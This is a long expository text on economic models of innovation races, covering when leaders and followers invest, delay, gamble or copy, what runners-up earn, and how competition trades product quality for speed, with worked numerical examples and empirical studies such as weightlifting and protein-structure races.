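In the races described so far, the firms choose their efforts at the same time. But an incumbent may be able to commit earlier, for example by building laboratories or hiring researchers. In *Innovation by Leaders*, Etro finds that the effect of such a commitment depends on whether new firms can enter the race.

If the number of rivals is fixed, the incumbent commits to less research than any of them. Each firm does less research when its rivals do less, so the incumbent can keep its old profits for longer by limiting its own effort. In the drastic case from the table, it would commit to an effort of 0.57 instead of 0.66, and the challenger would reduce its own from 0.69 to 0.67.

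If anyone can enter, the incumbent invests more than any other firm. Entrants keep joining until entry is no longer profitable, so if the incumbent invests less, others make up the difference. The overall chance of a discovery stays the same, so the incumbent cannot protect its old product by holding back. With a prize of 1 and an entry cost of 0.1, each entrant's effort is 0.9 and the incumbent's is 1, regardless of how much the old product earns.

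Etro concludes that a monopolist that keeps innovating may be a sign of open competition, while frequent changes of leader may be a sign of barriers to entry. This conclusion requires the incumbent to commit first, and it is least reliable where entry is so expensive that only a few firms can take part.

### When level rivals want to escape each other

Many races have no final prize. Firms keep improving their products, and their profits at any time depend on who is ahead. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) models industries of two firms in which a follower has to draw level before it can take the lead. How much research a firm does depends on how much an innovation would raise its profit. Two level firms with similar products compete their profits away, so each has a strong reason to get ahead.

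If innovations are very large, a firm one step ahead already earns almost all the profit the industry can offer. It gains little from another step, so its effort is close to zero. Suppose the leader earns 0.10 a year, the follower nothing and level firms 0.04 each, with the same interest rate and effort costs as before. Level firms then choose an effort of 0.26 and a follower chooses 0.17. If competition becomes so fierce that level firms earn nothing, their effort rises to 0.36, while the follower's falls to 0.12 because drawing level no longer brings an immediate profit.

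When each innovation is very small, a leader instead works about as hard as a firm level with its rival, because one more step is worth about the same to both. A follower can work harder than either, because Aghion and colleagues assume that a single success closes the whole gap. A follower five steps behind gains about five times as much from a success as the leader does, and makes about five times the effort. This holds only if the firms' products differ enough for both to make a profit. If the products are identical, a follower earns nothing even after it draws level, and hardly tries.

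*A Theory of Rivalry* (Rasmusen, 1989), a draft that its author abandoned, also finds that rivals work hardest when level, but in its model the leader works harder than the follower in every period except the last. As in the two-step race, a follower that draws level only brings on a costly contest. The leader's effort can stop the follower from catching up in Rasmusen's model, whereas in the model by Aghion and colleagues it can only extend the lead, so a leader already far enough ahead gains nothing from it.

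### When starting would set off a race

Competitors can also hold back before anyone is ahead. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 1999) considers two firms that could each start research toward a patent. Starting costs money that a firm cannot recover, and the patent's value changes at random. Even a lone firm would wait until the patent was worth well over the break-even amount, because it might lose value after the firm had paid.

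A firm that waits risks letting a rival start first and win. But once one firm starts, waiting becomes less valuable for the other, which may follow at once. The firm that moved first would then have started a race without gaining a head start. Weeds compares this to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until one breaks away near the end.

Which consideration wins depends on the numbers. Suppose that starting costs 1, there are no running costs, an active firm succeeds at a hazard rate of 0.2 a year and the interest rate is 0.1. Weeds's equations give the patent values at which firms start:

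| Yearly volatility of the patent's value | Lone firm | First of two rivals | Second of two rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 3 | 1.7 | 3.75 |
| 67% | 6 | 10 | 10 |

At the lower volatility, the fear of being beaten makes one firm start much earlier than it would alone. At the higher volatility, both firms wait until the patent is worth 10, while a lone firm would start at 6. Each has a smaller chance of winning than a lone firm, so it needs a larger prize to justify the same cost. If either started when the patent was worth between 5.8 and 10, the other would join immediately. Below 5.8, the first firm would have some time to itself, but not enough to make up for bringing the race forward.

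The firms can both hold back without an agreement, but this restraint is fragile. In another equilibrium, one firm starts early because it expects the other to. Weeds thinks joint delay is more likely because both firms do better under it, but this assumes that each trusts the other to see that. Weeds also assumes that a firm can respond instantly when its rival starts. If a firm could start in secret, it would gain time before its rival responded and have more reason to move first.

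In the 1999 version, the longest delays match those of two firms that agree on a common starting date. In a later version with the same title, Weeds (2000) compares rivals' delays with those under the best cooperative plan and finds that rivals wait longer than cooperating firms would.

### How a relaxed leader reacts to an approaching rival

A leader may ease off because its lead is safe or because finishing is worth less to it. Its effort alone may not show which reason applies, but its reaction to a rival's progress is more informative. The table shows a firm's best effort in the one-step race, first with no rival and then against a rival whose effort is 0.70.

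| Reason for low effort | No rival | Active rival |
|---|---|---|
| No rival is close | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| Success would displace an old product earning 0.05 a year | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| The prize is worth only 0.5 to this firm | 0.23 | 0.40 |

A leader that was resting on a safe lead nearly doubles its effort when a rival becomes a threat. An incumbent protecting its old profits increases its effort by an even larger proportion, because the rival's success would destroy those profits anyway. A firm that values the prize less also speeds up, but remains well behind the others. Before a rival appears, an observer can't tell this firm from the incumbent, so predicting its response requires knowing whether a rival's success would take away anything the firm already has.

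The leader may be slow to react as the follower catches up. In Doraszelski's model, a leader that is far ahead may let its stock of knowledge run down and resume work once the gap has narrowed. But if its stock is still growing, it may continue to slow down while the follower catches up. With the very large innovations studied by Aghion and colleagues, the leader does almost nothing until the follower draws level, and then both work at full effort.

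Firms that were waiting to avoid a race react most abruptly. In Weeds's high-volatility example, if one firm starts when the patent is worth 8, the other immediately goes from no research to a full project. Years of inactivity by both firms would not be evidence that either lacked interest in the prize.

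## Predicting which side takes bigger risks

Competitors choose how much risk to take as well as how much to spend. With the same staff and budget, a laboratory can refine a method that reliably brings small improvements, or try an unproven one that may bring a breakthrough or nothing. Risk and spending need separate predictions, because a follower may cut its spending and still put what remains into an unproven method.

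### Why a wider spread helps the follower

When the winner takes all, losing narrowly is no better than losing badly. The follower therefore has little to lose from a bad result, while an unusually good one may win it the race. The leader already expects to win, so a very good result adds nothing, but a bad one may lose it the race.

Suppose two laboratories have one round of work left and the leader is one unit of progress ahead. Both expect to make the same progress in that round, but each laboratory's actual progress follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, so it falls within 0.5 of the average about two-thirds of the time. The follower wins if it makes at least one unit more progress than the leader. If the two laboratories' results are independent, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71, and the follower wins about 8% of the time.

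If the follower switches to a method with the same average but a standard deviation of 2, the difference has a standard deviation of about 2.06 and the follower wins about 31% of the time. The riskier method would still be the better choice if it lowered the follower's expected progress by up to 1.9 units, almost twice the gap.

The leader can respond by copying the follower's method. If the method works, it works for both, and the gap stays much as it was. Let g be the lead, σ₁ and σ₂ the two standard deviations, and ρ the correlation between the results, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they move in step. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the follower's chance of winning is

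Φ(−g / √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂))

| Leader's method | Follower's method | Correlation | Follower's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0 | 8% |
| Safe | Long shot | 0 | 31% |
| Long shot | Long shot | 0 | 36% |
| Long shot | Long shot | 0.5 | 31% |
| Long shot | Long shot | 0.9 | 13% |
| Long shot | Long shot | 1 | 0% |

A leader that takes a long shot unrelated to the follower's only helps its rival. Copying the follower improves the leader's chances here if the correlation between their long shots is above about 0.47. Below that, the leader adds more uncertainty by leaving its safe method than it removes by matching the follower.

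*Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* generally advises contestants to maximise variability from a weak position and minimise it from a strong one, although a middle level is sometimes best. This advice depends on how the prize is awarded. If each laboratory earned an amount proportional to its own progress, neither would gain from greater variability.

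### Gambling with many rounds to go

In a longer race, a failed gamble leaves a competitor in a worse position for the next round, so it is less clear that a follower should gamble early. Cabral's *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance* (2003) finds that, under some conditions, the leader of an endless race still chooses the safe technology and the follower chooses the risky one.

In *Go for broke or play it safe?*, Anderson and Cabral (2007) model two competitors who can each influence how widely the gap between them varies, but not its average movement. Each side's profit at any moment depends on the gap and has an upper and lower limit. Players who give enough weight to future profits play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind.

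When neither firm is far ahead, both may gamble, and one then soon becomes dominant. In the earlier example based on Aghion and colleagues, level firms each earn 0.04 a year. An even chance of moving one step ahead and earning 0.10 or falling one step behind and earning nothing is worth 0.05 a year, so both would prefer to gamble.

A follower that can leave the race has another reason to gamble. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) models a race in which only the side currently ahead can make the final discovery. If both sides used the safe method, the gap would never change, and the follower would be paying for research that could not win. A follower that stays in the race must therefore use the risky method, however poor that method's average return.

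Suppose the risky method is as fast as the safe one on average, but its progress over a year has a standard deviation equal to a year of safe work. Research costs 1 a year, the prize is 10, the interest rate is 0.1 and whoever is ahead succeeds at a hazard rate of 0.4 a year. Liu's equations imply that the follower uses the risky method until it is about 1.4 years of safe work behind, then quits. If the prize is 20, it stays in until it is 2.1 years behind. Without the risky method, it would quit if it were behind at all, as in the race without luck described earlier.

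In Liu's model, the leader usually uses the safe method. But if the risky method is slightly faster on average, the leader also gambles when the follower is close to quitting, because one good result would drive the follower out and the lead is by then large enough to absorb a bad one. If the risky method is much faster, both sides use it all the time.

### Copying as the leader's defence

The leader in the numerical example knew which method the follower had chosen. Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, studies what happens when both choose at the same time. In each period, two firms with fixed budgets each pick one of two research paths. If they pick the same path, either both advance a step or neither does, but their results are independent if they pick different paths. Cabral's example is two laboratories looking for a better superconductor, where success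 depends on whether a material works and not on who tests it.

A leader that is far ahead loses more by being caught than it gains by extending its lead, so it wants to take the same path as the follower, while the follower wants to take a different one. Either firm does worse if the other can predict its choice, so if the paths are equally good, each firm chooses between them at random with equal chances.

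When one path is slightly better, a follower that takes the other path to differ from the leader falls further behind on average. Suppose the better path succeeds half the time and the other 40% of the time, and losing a step of its lead hurts the leader twice as much as gaining one helps it. If we treat a single period as a complete game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, the leader takes the better path 80% of the time and the follower takes it 20% of the time. The gap then grows by an average of 0.06 steps a period. The follower accepts this because the leader will probably take the better path, and a success they share would not close the gap.

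If the second path succeeded only 30% of the time, both firms would take the better one. Cabral proves the result only for paths of similar quality and, in the main version, only for large leads. The proof also assumes that when both firms take the same path, their results are equally correlated whichever path it is. Cabral conjectures that a leader would pull ahead more easily if it could see the follower's choice before making its own.

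Sailing has a version of this defence. In a two-boat race, Cabral notes, the leader's best strategy is to "cover" the boat behind by matching its moves, so that the same changes in wind affect both. Ross and Sharapov (2015), in *When the Leader Follows*, argue from America's Cup races that a leader can stay ahead by imitating the follower. An Imperial College London article on the study warns that imitation may not suit a leader whose goal is absolute performance, or one whose reputation could suffer. A firm that copies a rival's mistaken approach keeps its lead over that rival, but both may end up with a poor product.

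A leader with several rivals can't copy them all. Sharapov and Ross (2023), in *Whom should a leader imitate?*, compare copying the rival most similar to the leader with copying the one ranked closest behind it, and find that either simple rule can help. Copying protects a laboratory less when it has many small challengers, each trying something different, than when it has only one.

### When the usual method becomes too expensive

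A follower may also turn to an unusual method because it can no longer afford the usual one. *Two Ways to the Top* (Andrews, 2016) models two firms that repeatedly race to improve a product, each time choosing between a "standard" and a "crazy" technology. Success with either puts the follower in front. For a given effort, the standard technology is more likely to succeed than the crazy one, but it costs more the further behind the follower is, because the follower must first acquire the leader's knowledge and skills. The crazy technology costs the same at any distance.

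Andrews's example is from the 1980s, when Bednorz and Müller discovered a new kind of superconductor at an IBM laboratory in Zurich. Most of the field expected progress to come from organic compounds. Bednorz and Müller were not experts in those, and worked instead on perovskites, a class of oxides. Their material superconducted at 30 degrees above absolute zero, far above the previous record.

In the model, the follower switches to the crazy technology once the gap is large enough, and stays with it until it succeeds. After switching, the follower's effort no longer depends on how far behind it is. A bigger lead cannot discourage it further, so the leader's only remaining reason to advance is the extra profit.

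Making the crazy technology a little cheaper also changes how firms behave before they use it. They have less to lose by falling far behind and less to gain by getting far ahead, so both work less hard while the gap is small. Andrews finds that they may then spend less time using the crazy technology overall, because large gaps open less often and the follower closes them sooner.

Andrews contrasts this follower with the one in Anderson and Cabral's model, which takes a large gamble. The difference matters for predicting what a real follower will do if the leader's methods leak or a supplier starts selling them. The standard route then becomes cheaper, so Andrews's follower has less reason to try an unusual one, but Anderson and Cabral's follower would still want a wide spread of outcomes because it needs one to win.

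### Rank and risk in sport

Firms rarely reveal how risky they meant a project to be, so some of the best evidence comes from sport. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 weightlifters at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. Lifters declare each weight before attempting it. A heavier weight earns a better score if lifted but raises the chance of failure, so the declaration shows how much risk a lifter intended to take, regardless of the outcome. Genakos and Pagliero could also compare the same athlete at different ranks within one competition, which removes differences in ability.

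Lifters just behind the leader took more risk than the leader. Risk peaked at sixth place, where a lifter declared at least 1.8 kg more than when ranked first, or about half the usual increase between attempts. It then declined, and below seventeenth place lifters took no more risk than the leader. Someone that far down is unlikely to reach the medals even with a successful gamble, and the rewards for gaining a few places there are small. Among neighbouring ranks, risk differed most between first and second and between third and fourth, where a place matters most.

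The gambles were modest. Each extra kilogram lowered the chance of success by about one percentage point, so the sixth-placed lifter's chance fell by roughly two points.

The same athlete was also at least 10 percentage points more likely to lift a given weight when ranked sixth than when ranked first, which Genakos and Pagliero think may be due to pressure. Someone who saw only the failures might conclude that leaders were taking bigger risks. A research leader's failed projects could mislead in the same way, so its choice of projects is a better guide to how much risk it takes.

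Other studies disagree about what leaders do. *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings* (Nishihata and Otani, 2024) finds that bench-press competitors attempt heavier weights under pressure from rivals ranked below them as well as above. By contrast, Genakos and Pagliero's lifters declared 1.2 kg less when the rival below was close and the one above was far away. *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024) reports that Taylor (2003) found that leading mutual fund managers took more risk, and followers less, when there were interim reviews. A leading manager who expects rivals to bet on a rising market may be safer making the same bet, as in the copying example. *Leading Effect, Risk Taking and Sabotage in Two Stage Tournaments* found no extra risk-taking by professional teams that were behind.

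The evidence best supports the prediction that a competitor takes somewhat more risk when it is close behind a position worth much more than its own. It gives less support to the idea that the competitor furthest behind is the most reckless. The evidence comes from individuals and teams whose next attempt is minutes or months away, and a firm choosing a research programme for several years may behave differently.

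### Who bears the risk

In all these models, a failed gamble sets back only the side that took it. The same is true of the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), where unsafe choices could harm only the participant who made them. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by contrast, the firms create a danger for everyone. A follower with an 8% chance of winning the prize has less to lose in a shared disaster than a leader with a 92% chance. But if the disaster would also take away things the follower already has, such as its existing business, the follower has something to lose however far behind it is.

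### What the models leave out

Most of these models hold effort fixed to study risk, but risk and effort affect each other. In Kräkel's *Optimal Risk Taking in an Uneven Tournament Game with Risk Averse Players*, two unequal players first choose their risks, then see the overall risk and choose their efforts. Risk therefore changes how hard both sides try as well as who is likely to win.

In the one-round example, when the laboratories are level and both use the safe method, an extra 0.1 units of progress raises a laboratory's chance of winning by 5.6 percentage points. If one of them takes the long shot, the same progress adds only 1.9 points, so both have less reason to work. The effect reverses when one laboratory leads by two units. Extra progress then adds only 0.1 points to the leader's chance if the follower plays safe, but 1.2 points if the follower takes the long shot. A follower's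 long shot can therefore keep a leader working when it would otherwise have relaxed.

Cabral and Andrews also allow each firm only one approach at a time. A large laboratory can continue with its main method and pay a small team to copy the follower's long shot, getting much of the protection of copying at a fraction of the cost. In these models, everyone also knows each method's odds of success. Real competitors may disagree about those odds, so a follower may believe a project is better even though outsiders see it as a desperate gamble. None of the models covers a competitor that speeds up by accepting lower quality.

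## Working out what second place pays

In the two-step race described so far, the loser receives nothing. Real runners-up often get a second prize, such as a smaller share of the market or a paper in a lesser journal. A second prize usually lowers effort because it shrinks the difference between winning and losing.

The lottery contest between two equals is the simplest case. If the winner gets W and the loser gets L, each contender gets at least L, so they compete only for W − L and each puts in effort worth (W − L)/4. With W at 1, a second prize of 0.4 cuts each side's effort from 0.25 to 0.15, the same as if the first prize were 0.6 and the loser got nothing.

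In a race, the loser may also have to do something to collect. That rule can matter as much as the amount.

### A second prize in the two-step race

Suppose the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0.4. Under an automatic rule, the loser collects as soon as the winner finishes, however few steps the loser has completed. Under an earned rule, the loser collects only after completing its remaining steps, which it can do at its own pace.

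Let v be the value of being level with one step left, and let ℓ be what the follower's place is worth at the moment the leader wins. With a and b for the leader's and follower's efforts, and B for the value of the follower's place, the follower's equation becomes

0.1 B = b(v − B) + a(ℓ − B) − b²/2, with b = v − B

Under the automatic rule, ℓ is 0.4. Under the earned rule, a follower with two steps left still has to work through both of them alone, which takes years at the modest effort that a prize of 0.4 justifies, so ℓ is only 0.08. A loser with one step left is in a better position, worth 0.20. Solving backwards from the finish gives these results:

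| | No second prize | Automatic 0.4 | Earned 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort of each, both two steps left | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Leader's effort, one step ahead | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Follower's effort, one step behind | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Effort of each, both one step left | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Value of the follower's place | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Leader's chance of winning | 83% | 84% | 80% |
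| Average wait for the first finish, years | 3.1 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

The leader works less under either rule because losing is not as bad. The follower's effort depends on how much it would gain by drawing level. The automatic prize adds 0.22 to the value of being level but 0.30 to the value of being behind, since a follower will probably collect the 0.4 soon, so catching up is worth less than before. Under this rule, a firm that falls behind at the start of the race is no worse off. The earned prize adds more to the value of being level than to the value of being behind, because a level firm is close to finishing, so the follower has more reason to catch up.

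The increase from 0.25 to 0.28 is small, and a bigger earned prize adds little, since the follower's effort peaks at about 0.29, with a second prize of around 0.6. The rules differ more when staying in the race has a fixed cost. If that cost is 0.04 a year, a follower with no second prize quits, as in the earlier example. Under the automatic rule it also quits and waits for the second prize. Under the earned rule it stays, because being level is now worth 0.32 and progress can cost as little as 0.28 per unit.

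All this assumes the second prize is extra money. If it comes out of the winner's share instead, with 0.7 for the winner and 0.3 for the loser, the follower's effort falls to 0.20 under the earned rule and 0.12 under the automatic one. Sharing a fixed prize does not make this follower try harder under either rule.

### Imitation after a rival's success

For many firms, the second prize is the chance to copy the winner. When copying is free and instant, as in Reinganum's 1982 model, the loser in effect gets this prize automatically. If the prize is large enough, each firm would rather lose now than keep racing. In the one-step race, this happens when the loser gets more than 0.64, the value of racing alone. When the loser gets 0.8, two rivals each choose an effort of 0.29, less than the 0.36 chosen by a firm with no rival.

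Denicolò and Franzoni (2010), in *On the Winner-Take-All Principle in Innovation Races*, argue that letting later independent inventors share the original inventor's market may turn the race into a waiting game and encourage wasteful duplication. They find winner-take-all preferable in a broad set of circumstances. Henry (2022), in *Runner-Up Patents*, defends letting later inventors share the patent, but only if they finish within a set time. Henry accepts that this may weaken the incentive to do research, but finds that the benefit of more competition in the product market outweighs the loss under very general conditions. The deadline also makes waiting less attractive, since a firm that has done nothing by the time its rival succeeds will probably miss it.

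Most copying takes some work, so it resembles an earned prize, but the winner's success can make that work easier. If everyone can learn how to do the first of the two steps from the leader's finished product, a follower that loses has only one step left before it can collect its 0.4. Its effort during the race drops from 0.28 to 0.21, below the level with no second prize, because it can wait for the leader to work out the first step.

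Patents reduce what second place pays by making copying harder. IPWatchdog's *How Patent Races Impact Innovation* (2020) reports that losers of patent races are almost three times as likely as winners to abandon their invention, and that those who continue have to find a different technical route around the winner's patent. They may still profit, but they have to do extra research first.

### Several prizes, step prizes and proportional prizes

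In 1902 the statistician Francis Galton asked how to divide £100 between the first and second competitors in a contest, and proposed a ratio of three to one. He did not say what the division should achieve. Moldovanu and Sela (2001), in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, assume the aim is to maximize total effort by contestants who differ in ability and each know only their own ability.

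With two contestants, only the gap between the prizes matters, so the whole sum should go to the winner. With three or more, a second prize leads the ablest contestants to ease off, because second place is now a comfortable result. Those of middling or low ability try harder, because they are more likely to come second than first. If the burden of effort rises in proportion to effort, or more slowly, the effort lost from the ablest always outweighs the effort gained from the others, and a single prize is best. If each extra unit of effort is more burdensome than the last, weaker contestants can add effort easily because they start from a low level, and several prizes may be best. In one example with three contestants, where the burden rises with the square of effort, Moldovanu and Sela find that it is best to give about 63% of the sum to the winner and 37% to the runner-up.

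This case for a second prize may fail when contestants can choose the spread of their results as well as their effort. Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2023) model such contests in *Choosing Your Own Luck* and find that winner-take-all produces the most effort, whatever the shape of the cost of effort. Graff Zivin and Lyons also found support for a single prize, though they measured novelty rather than effort. Their paper, *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, reports a field experiment with a large life sciences company in which winner-take-all pay led to significantly more novel innovations than the same sum shared among the ten best.

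A prize for each step is another way to pay a competitor that will not finish first. Konrad and Kovenock show that when the higher effort always wins a battle, such prizes can give a follower a better chance of winning the next battle if it is further behind. If the final prize is 1 and each battle pays its winner 0.1, a follower one battle behind wins the next one less than 5% of the time, but a follower two or more behind wins it half the time. Drawing level is worth nothing to the nearer follower, as in the earlier best-of-three contest, so it fights only for the 0.1, while the leader defends its whole advantage. When the gap is wider, the leader stays ahead even if it loses the battle, so it too fights only for the 0.1.

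Sela and Tsahi's *On the Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Best-of-Three All-Pay Auctions* finds that moving part of a fixed prize sum from the final prize to earlier matches raises total effort if the players are unequal but doesn't change it if they are equal.

Under a proportional prize, each player's share of the prize equals their share of the total achievement, so extra work earns more. Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020), in *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, compared this rule in the laboratory with a lottery and a contest in which the best performer takes everything. For two equal players, a prize of 100 and moderate luck, theory predicts an effort of 71 when the best performer takes everything and 35 under the other two rules. Players did try hardest when the best performer took everything. They also tried harder in the lottery than under the proportional rule, although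 theory predicted equal effort.

An earlier experiment gave the opposite ranking. In *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests* (2010), Cason and colleagues found that proportional prizes drew more entrants and more total achievement than a winner-take-all tournament. The results probably differ because people could stay out of this contest and some were weaker than others. Proportional prizes discouraged the weaker entrants less, and Cason and colleagues found no change in how the stronger ones performed. The 2010 result is more relevant to a follower deciding whether to race at all.

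### What losing costs a scientist

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured what scientists get when they are "scooped", meaning that another team publishes the same finding first. Science has a reputation for giving all the credit to the first team. They studied structural biology, where teams work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Two teams that solve the same protein have done nearly the same work, so their rewards are easy to compare.

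Journals require these teams to deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The archive keeps each deposit secret until its release, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein counted a race whenever two or more teams had independently deposited the same or a very similar protein before any of them could see a rival's result. The winner was the team whose structure was released first. Because the archive eventually releases even unpublished work, the data still include losing teams that gave up after depositing.

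The method identified 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects. Winners were slightly more likely to come from top universities, but adjusting for this and other differences hardly changed the results. The order of release matched the order of publication in only 83% of the 99 races for which Hill and Stein had both publication dates, so the true penalty may be somewhat larger than their estimate.

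Losing papers received 21% fewer citations than winning papers over five years. If the winner gets 100 citations, the loser gets 79, or 44% of their combined total. Losing papers were about 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, but only 2.6 percentage points less likely to be published at all, from a base of 88%. Publishing in less prominent journals accounted for most of the lost citations.

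Results varied considerably around the average. Papers released within about a month of the winner's received no fewer citations than the winner's, while those released eight months later received half as many. Some of the slower teams may have chosen to delay, however. Reputation also mattered. When a little-known laboratory beat a prominent one, the prominent laboratory received 54% of the citations.

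Since both teams had already finished, these races show what second place pays but not how it affects effort. Hill and Stein also looked at teams that had collected their data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival's came out. Those that carried on took 1.4 years longer than teams beaten after depositing. They were more likely to add further proteins, write about what the protein does, and use a technique that builds a new model from a similar known structure, such as the winner's. Their citation penalty was 28%. These teams seem to have earned their second prize through further work, which imitation made easier. But teams that gave up before depositing are missing from the data, so it cannot show how many followers kept working because of the prize.

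Hill and Stein then surveyed structural biologists, and 822 replied. On average, they estimated a 27% chance of being scooped between submission and publication. The actual rate was 3% across the archive and 8% in the cases most like the one the survey described. They also expected the loser to get 41 citations for every 100 the winner got. Hill told Kellogg Insight in *Scientists Don't Want to Get Scooped* (2025) that "they think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not."

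Only 9% of the scientists approached took part in the survey, and the most anxious may have been keener to answer. Losing a race can also affect more than one paper, since scientists early in their careers received 34% fewer citations to their later work after a loss. But the survey question was specifically about the losing paper's citations, and respondents were far too pessimistic about those.

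### Estimating the second prize in a real race

The best starting point is to compare what winners and runners-up earned over the same number of years in earlier races in the same field. The comparison should include runners-up that gave up, or second place will look better than it is. It should also allow for how late and how well known the runner-up was, since both made a large difference in structural biology.

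The next step is to separate what a loser gets for finishing from what it would get by quitting. Suppose a winning drug earns 100 million, a second drug launched a year later earns 40 million, and a company that stops work can sell its patents and equipment for 10 million. The second prize is 40% of the first, but the losing company would get 10 million of it by stopping. It therefore gains only 30 million by finishing, and will continue only if finishing costs less than that. Some competitors are worse off if a rival wins than if nobody does, which makes the second prize negative for them.

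Competitors' statements that only first place counts are poor evidence of what second place is worth. The structural biologists had spent their careers in these races and still overestimated the citation penalty almost threefold. A company may also have reasons to exaggerate, such as persuading investors to pay for more research.

Firms' beliefs about what they would receive for losing help to predict how hard they will work, even when those beliefs are wrong. Suppose that the two firms in the one-step race would automatically receive 0.79 for losing but believe, like the biologists, that they would receive 0.41. Each then chooses an effort of 0.47, instead of the 0.30 it would choose if both knew the true figure. An observer who used the true figure would expect much less effort than the firms actually make. Firms that have lost before and seen what they received may choose an effort closer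 to 0.30.

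## Checking whether speed is bought with quality

In the two-step race, a firm can go faster only by spending more. Many real competitors can also stop work sooner and release something worse. A scientist can leave out a control experiment, and a company can launch a product with faults it knows about. This makes the result reliably worse, whereas betting on a long shot makes it less predictable.

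### When to stop improving

Suppose a firm has an idea for a product and must decide how long to develop it. After m periods, the product's quality is Q = 1 − e^(−m), where 1 is perfect, and the firm's reward is proportional to quality. The early periods add a lot and the later ones very little. Let Q′ be the rate at which quality rises. A firm working alone should continue for as long as quality grows by a larger percentage per period than the interest rate r, and stop when

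Q′/Q = r

At an interest rate of 0.1, that happens after 2.4 periods, when quality is 0.91.

If a rival releases its own product at a hazard rate h of 0.5 and the runner-up gets nothing, each extra period of work risks the whole reward as well as costing interest. The firm therefore releases when Q′/Q = r + h, which happens after 0.98 periods, at a quality of 0.63. The rival has the same effect as raising the interest rate from 0.1 to 0.6. Three such rivals would have the same effect as raising it to 1.6, and quality would fall to 0.38.

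If the runner-up keeps a share s of the reward, the firm stops when

Q′/Q = r + h(1 − s)e^(−hm) / [s + (1 − s)e^(−hm)]

The last term is the rate at which the firm's expected share of the reward falls as it waits. When the structural biologists in the previous section lost a race, they received 79% as many citations as the winner, but they expected to receive 41%. The table shows how each figure would affect quality.

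| Situation | Periods of work | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 2.40 | 0.91 |
| Rival, runner-up keeps 79% | 2.08 | 0.87 |
| Rival, runner-up keeps 41% | 1.45 | 0.77 |
| Rival, runner-up gets nothing | 0.98 | 0.63 |

In this example, the true penalty for coming second lowers quality by about 0.03, and scientists' overestimate of that penalty lowers it by a further 0.11. Telling competitors what losers really get might therefore improve quality more than raising the second prize.

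In the example, the rival's speed is fixed and the firm keeps to its release date even if the rival releases first. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) model two scientists who each choose a release date in response to the other. Both release sooner if the gap between the first and second prizes is larger, if a competitor is more likely to exist, or if the two probably started at about the same time.

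### Keeping an idea secret while it matures

Charles Darwin spent years on a full account of natural selection. In 1858, he received a paper by Alfred Russel Wallace with much the same theory, and decided to publish a short sketch instead. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) models researchers in Darwin's position before Wallace's paper arrived. Each has a breakthrough at a random moment, keeps it secret, and chooses how long to develop it. Nobody knows whether a rival has had the same idea until the rival publishes, and whoever publishes second gets nothing.

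Competition can greatly shorten the time a researcher spends developing an idea. In an example from the 2013 version of the paper, Bobtcheff and colleagues assume that a project costs 1 to write up, its payoff grows by 5% a year and the interest rate is 10%. A researcher with no rivals would develop the idea for 13.86 years before publishing. If there is one equally able rival, and each takes a year on average to have the breakthrough, the researcher would develop the idea for only 0.93 years. The prospect of entering this race is worth only 9% of what it would be without the rival.

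Ability affects quality in two opposite ways. If both researchers have breakthroughs more often, each has more to fear from the other and publishes sooner. If their projects instead improve by a larger percentage each year, they gain more by waiting and publish later. In a field where breakthroughs are becoming more frequent, the model predicts that researchers will spend less time developing later ideas than earlier ones.

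### When a later, better product wins

A company that launches first may still lose its customers to a better product. Suppose one firm launches after one period of work, at a quality of 0.63, and another after two periods, at 0.86. Customers spend a total of 1 per period. The first firm has the market to itself for one period, and then the two share it.

If each firm's share is proportional to its quality, the second firm gets 58% of sales and earns more than the first only if both products stay on the market for more than 6.4 periods. If shares are proportional to the cube of quality, as in a contest with an exponent of 3, the second firm gets 72% and needs more than 2.3 periods. If everyone buys the better product, the second firm needs more than one period. A late firm therefore loses least when the product will sell for a long time, customers notice quality and switching is easy. The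 calculation ignores interest and assumes that the first firm never improves its product.

*New Product Development* (Cohen, Eliashberg and Ho, 1996) finds that a firm that becomes faster at developing products always ends up with a better product but does not necessarily launch it earlier. In the winner-take-all example above, doubling the firm's speed of improvement raises quality from 0.63 to 0.77 but brings the launch forward by only a quarter, from 0.98 periods to 0.73, because the firm uses part of its extra speed to make a better product.

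Firms can also develop products faster by spending more money instead of lowering quality. Bayus, in *Speed-to-Market and New Product Performance Trade-offs*, reports that managers describe the choice as good, fast or cheap, "pick any two". A premature launch does not prove that a firm is racing a rival. *An analysis of several new product performance metrics* (2000) shows that even a monopolist may launch too early, with too weak a product, if it manages development to meet a cost target.

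### Evidence from protein structures

The quality of research is usually hard to measure separately from its importance. Hill and Stein again used the Protein Data Bank, the archive of protein shapes, because it scores every structure on how well the scientists did the work. Hill and Stein combined three of these measures into an index: how detailed the X-ray data is, how well the proposed shape fits data set aside for testing, and how many of its bond angles are implausible. The archive calculates or checks these scores itself, so scientists cannot inflate them.

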